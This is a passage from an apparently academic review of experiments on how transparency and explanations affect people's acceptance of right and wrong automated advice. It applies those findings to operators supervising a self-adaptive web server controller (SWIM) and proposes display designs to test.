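The evidence is less settled than these experiments suggest. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites other reviews and meta-analyses that associate transparency with more accurate use of automation and no increase in time or workload.

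Part of the disagreement probably comes from the word "transparency", because its practical meaning depends on the task. The experiment's report cites Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) and van de Merwe and colleagues for this point. One display might list sensor readings and another might compare two plans. Averaging the results for both is not much help to someone designing a screen for web servers.

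In the on-road study *What and When to Explain?* (2023), passengers felt safer, more trusting and more aware of the situation when a display showed what their automated vehicle perceived, even if it did not explain the causes of the vehicle's behaviour. The display added no mental burden. These results are passengers' impressions, and they don't establish whether anyone noticed a mistake. But a display like this could reveal a mistake that an explanation would leave out. If the screen shows every car on the road but not the cyclist ahead, the passenger can immediately see that the cyclist is missing, whereas an explanation such as "continuing because the road is clear" would repeat the vehicle's mistake.

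For SWIM, the equivalent is a chart of actual traffic drawn over the forecast. It explains nothing about the planner, but an operator could see within seconds that the spike has already lasted longer than predicted.

### Why people accept wrong advice with reasons attached

Transparency can help people tell good advice from bad while also making them too willing to accept advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes two earlier experiments on uninhabited vehicles, by Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) and by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), that found both effects. Most of the improvement came from people accepting more of the right advice rather than rejecting more of the wrong advice. In a third experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), higher transparency led people to reject less of the wrong advice and made them worse at telling right advice from wrong. The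 loan experiment by He and colleagues had a similarly bad result with explanations of a prediction.

The harm is real but doesn't always happen. One likely reason is that people don't study the extra information closely enough to find the mistake. According to theories of supervisory monitoring, people look at information when they expect it to be worth the effort, and a reliable system gives them little reason to look.

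Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong decision costs $100, and that a full check takes a minute, costs $5 and always finds the mistake. If 25% of decisions are wrong, a check prevents an average loss of $25, so a sensible operator checks. If 2% are wrong, it prevents an average loss of only $2, so the operator lets the decision pass. An explanation that cuts the check to ten seconds lowers its cost to about $0.80, which makes checking worthwhile even at the 2% rate. An explanation that only makes the decision sound plausible discourages checking. If 6% of decisions are wrong, a full check is just worth making, but an operator will stop checking if a fluent explanation persuades them that the rate is 3%.

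This is the main reply to the evidence on over-reliance. Explanations should help when they make checking a decision much cheaper than making it again from scratch. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) take a cost-benefit view of this kind in *When do XAI methods work?*

This would fit the contrast between the robot routes of Sukkerd and colleagues, which people could check on the screen, and the loan predictions, which they could not. The fuller display for uninhabited vehicles also made checking easier by showing the expected effects for both options side by side. However, none of these experiments varied only how hard it was to check, and the vehicle experiments by Tatasciore and by Bhaskara show that even similar tasks can give different results.

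Quick checks can also be unreliable. The detailed boxes in the drone study included frames from the video so that people would not have to search for the right feed. Some participants looked at these frames instead of the live video. That saves time, but a program that has mistaken a ball for a person will choose the frames in which it made that mistake. The evidence has to come from a source the mistake hasn't affected, such as the live feed or, for SWIM, the traffic measurements and the advertising schedule.

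A second reply, which the evidence already discussed supports only weakly, is that people should commit to their own view before they see the machine's. Someone who has already decided that a spike will last an hour has something to compare with a forecast of two minutes. Everyone in the loan experiment first judged each application on their own, yet people who saw explanations usually gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people made the opposite mistake and mostly turned down correct advice.

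Committing to a decision before seeing the advice therefore doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice, and it may make them resist good advice. Neither result isolates the effect of committing first, because that would require a second group that saw the advice immediately.

Making operators commit to a view on every decision would also move them from on the loop to in the loop. A lighter version could ask one question, such as "Will this spike last more than three minutes?", before the screen shows the controller's choice, and only when a lot depends on the answer. The operator could answer with one tap and may have better information about the spike than the controller has. If the operator answers yes but the forecast is for a shorter spike, the screen could point out the conflict. None of these experiments tried this, so it is a proposal to test.

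### From drones to web servers

The biggest difference for a software operator is that the system is rarely wrong. In the vehicle experiment, 25% of the recommendations were wrong, and three of the five drone missions contained a false report. An operator whose controller errs 2% of the time may see no mistakes during a quiet shift.

An experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023), also described in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, suggests that the benefit of transparency depends heavily on the program's reliability. Higher transparency helped people reject more of the program's wrong advice when they knew it was less reliable, but did not correct their tendency to accept wrong advice when they knew it was more reliable. Gegoff and colleagues concluded that people may not have looked closely enough at the information. If the same applies to SWIM, explanations will help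 least with the reliable controllers that companies most want to deploy, and a benefit measured when one decision in four is wrong will overstate what operators gain.

In the drone study, most people did not check both reports when two arrived at once. A web operator in an outage may face alerts from the load balancer, the database and the payment system as well as the controller, and would probably not read a separate explanation for each. Combining the explanations into one message about the assumption they share, for example that traffic will fall within two minutes, might work better.

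The findings about time limits apply better to operators of self-adaptive software. Students with 25 seconds per mission decided faster with the fuller display, so a SWIM operator could plausibly use a short comparison within a minute. But the students had to answer every time, whereas an operator on the loop accepts a decision by doing nothing, even while on the phone or looking at another screen. An experiment that requires an answer can't measure how often operators accept a decision because they missed it.

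Software operators may have an easier task in some respects. Participants in the drone study struggled to make out objects in a moving picture, whereas a SWIM operator can compare two lines on a chart. Many software decisions, such as a dimmer change, are also easier to undo than a ship's turn, so an operator who suspects a mistake can act on a quick check and reverse that action if the suspicion proves wrong.

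Some of these differences would make the benefit larger for a SWIM controller and others would make it smaller, but nobody has measured by how much. It would therefore be a mistake to expect a benefit of the same size as in these experiments. The design of the better displays is safer to borrow. A team could show the controller's option beside the main alternative, with the expected effect of each, and show live traffic beside the forecast used to estimate those effects. It could then test the screen with its own operators on shifts where most decisions are sound, other alerts keep arriving, and the controller goes ahead unless the operator objects.
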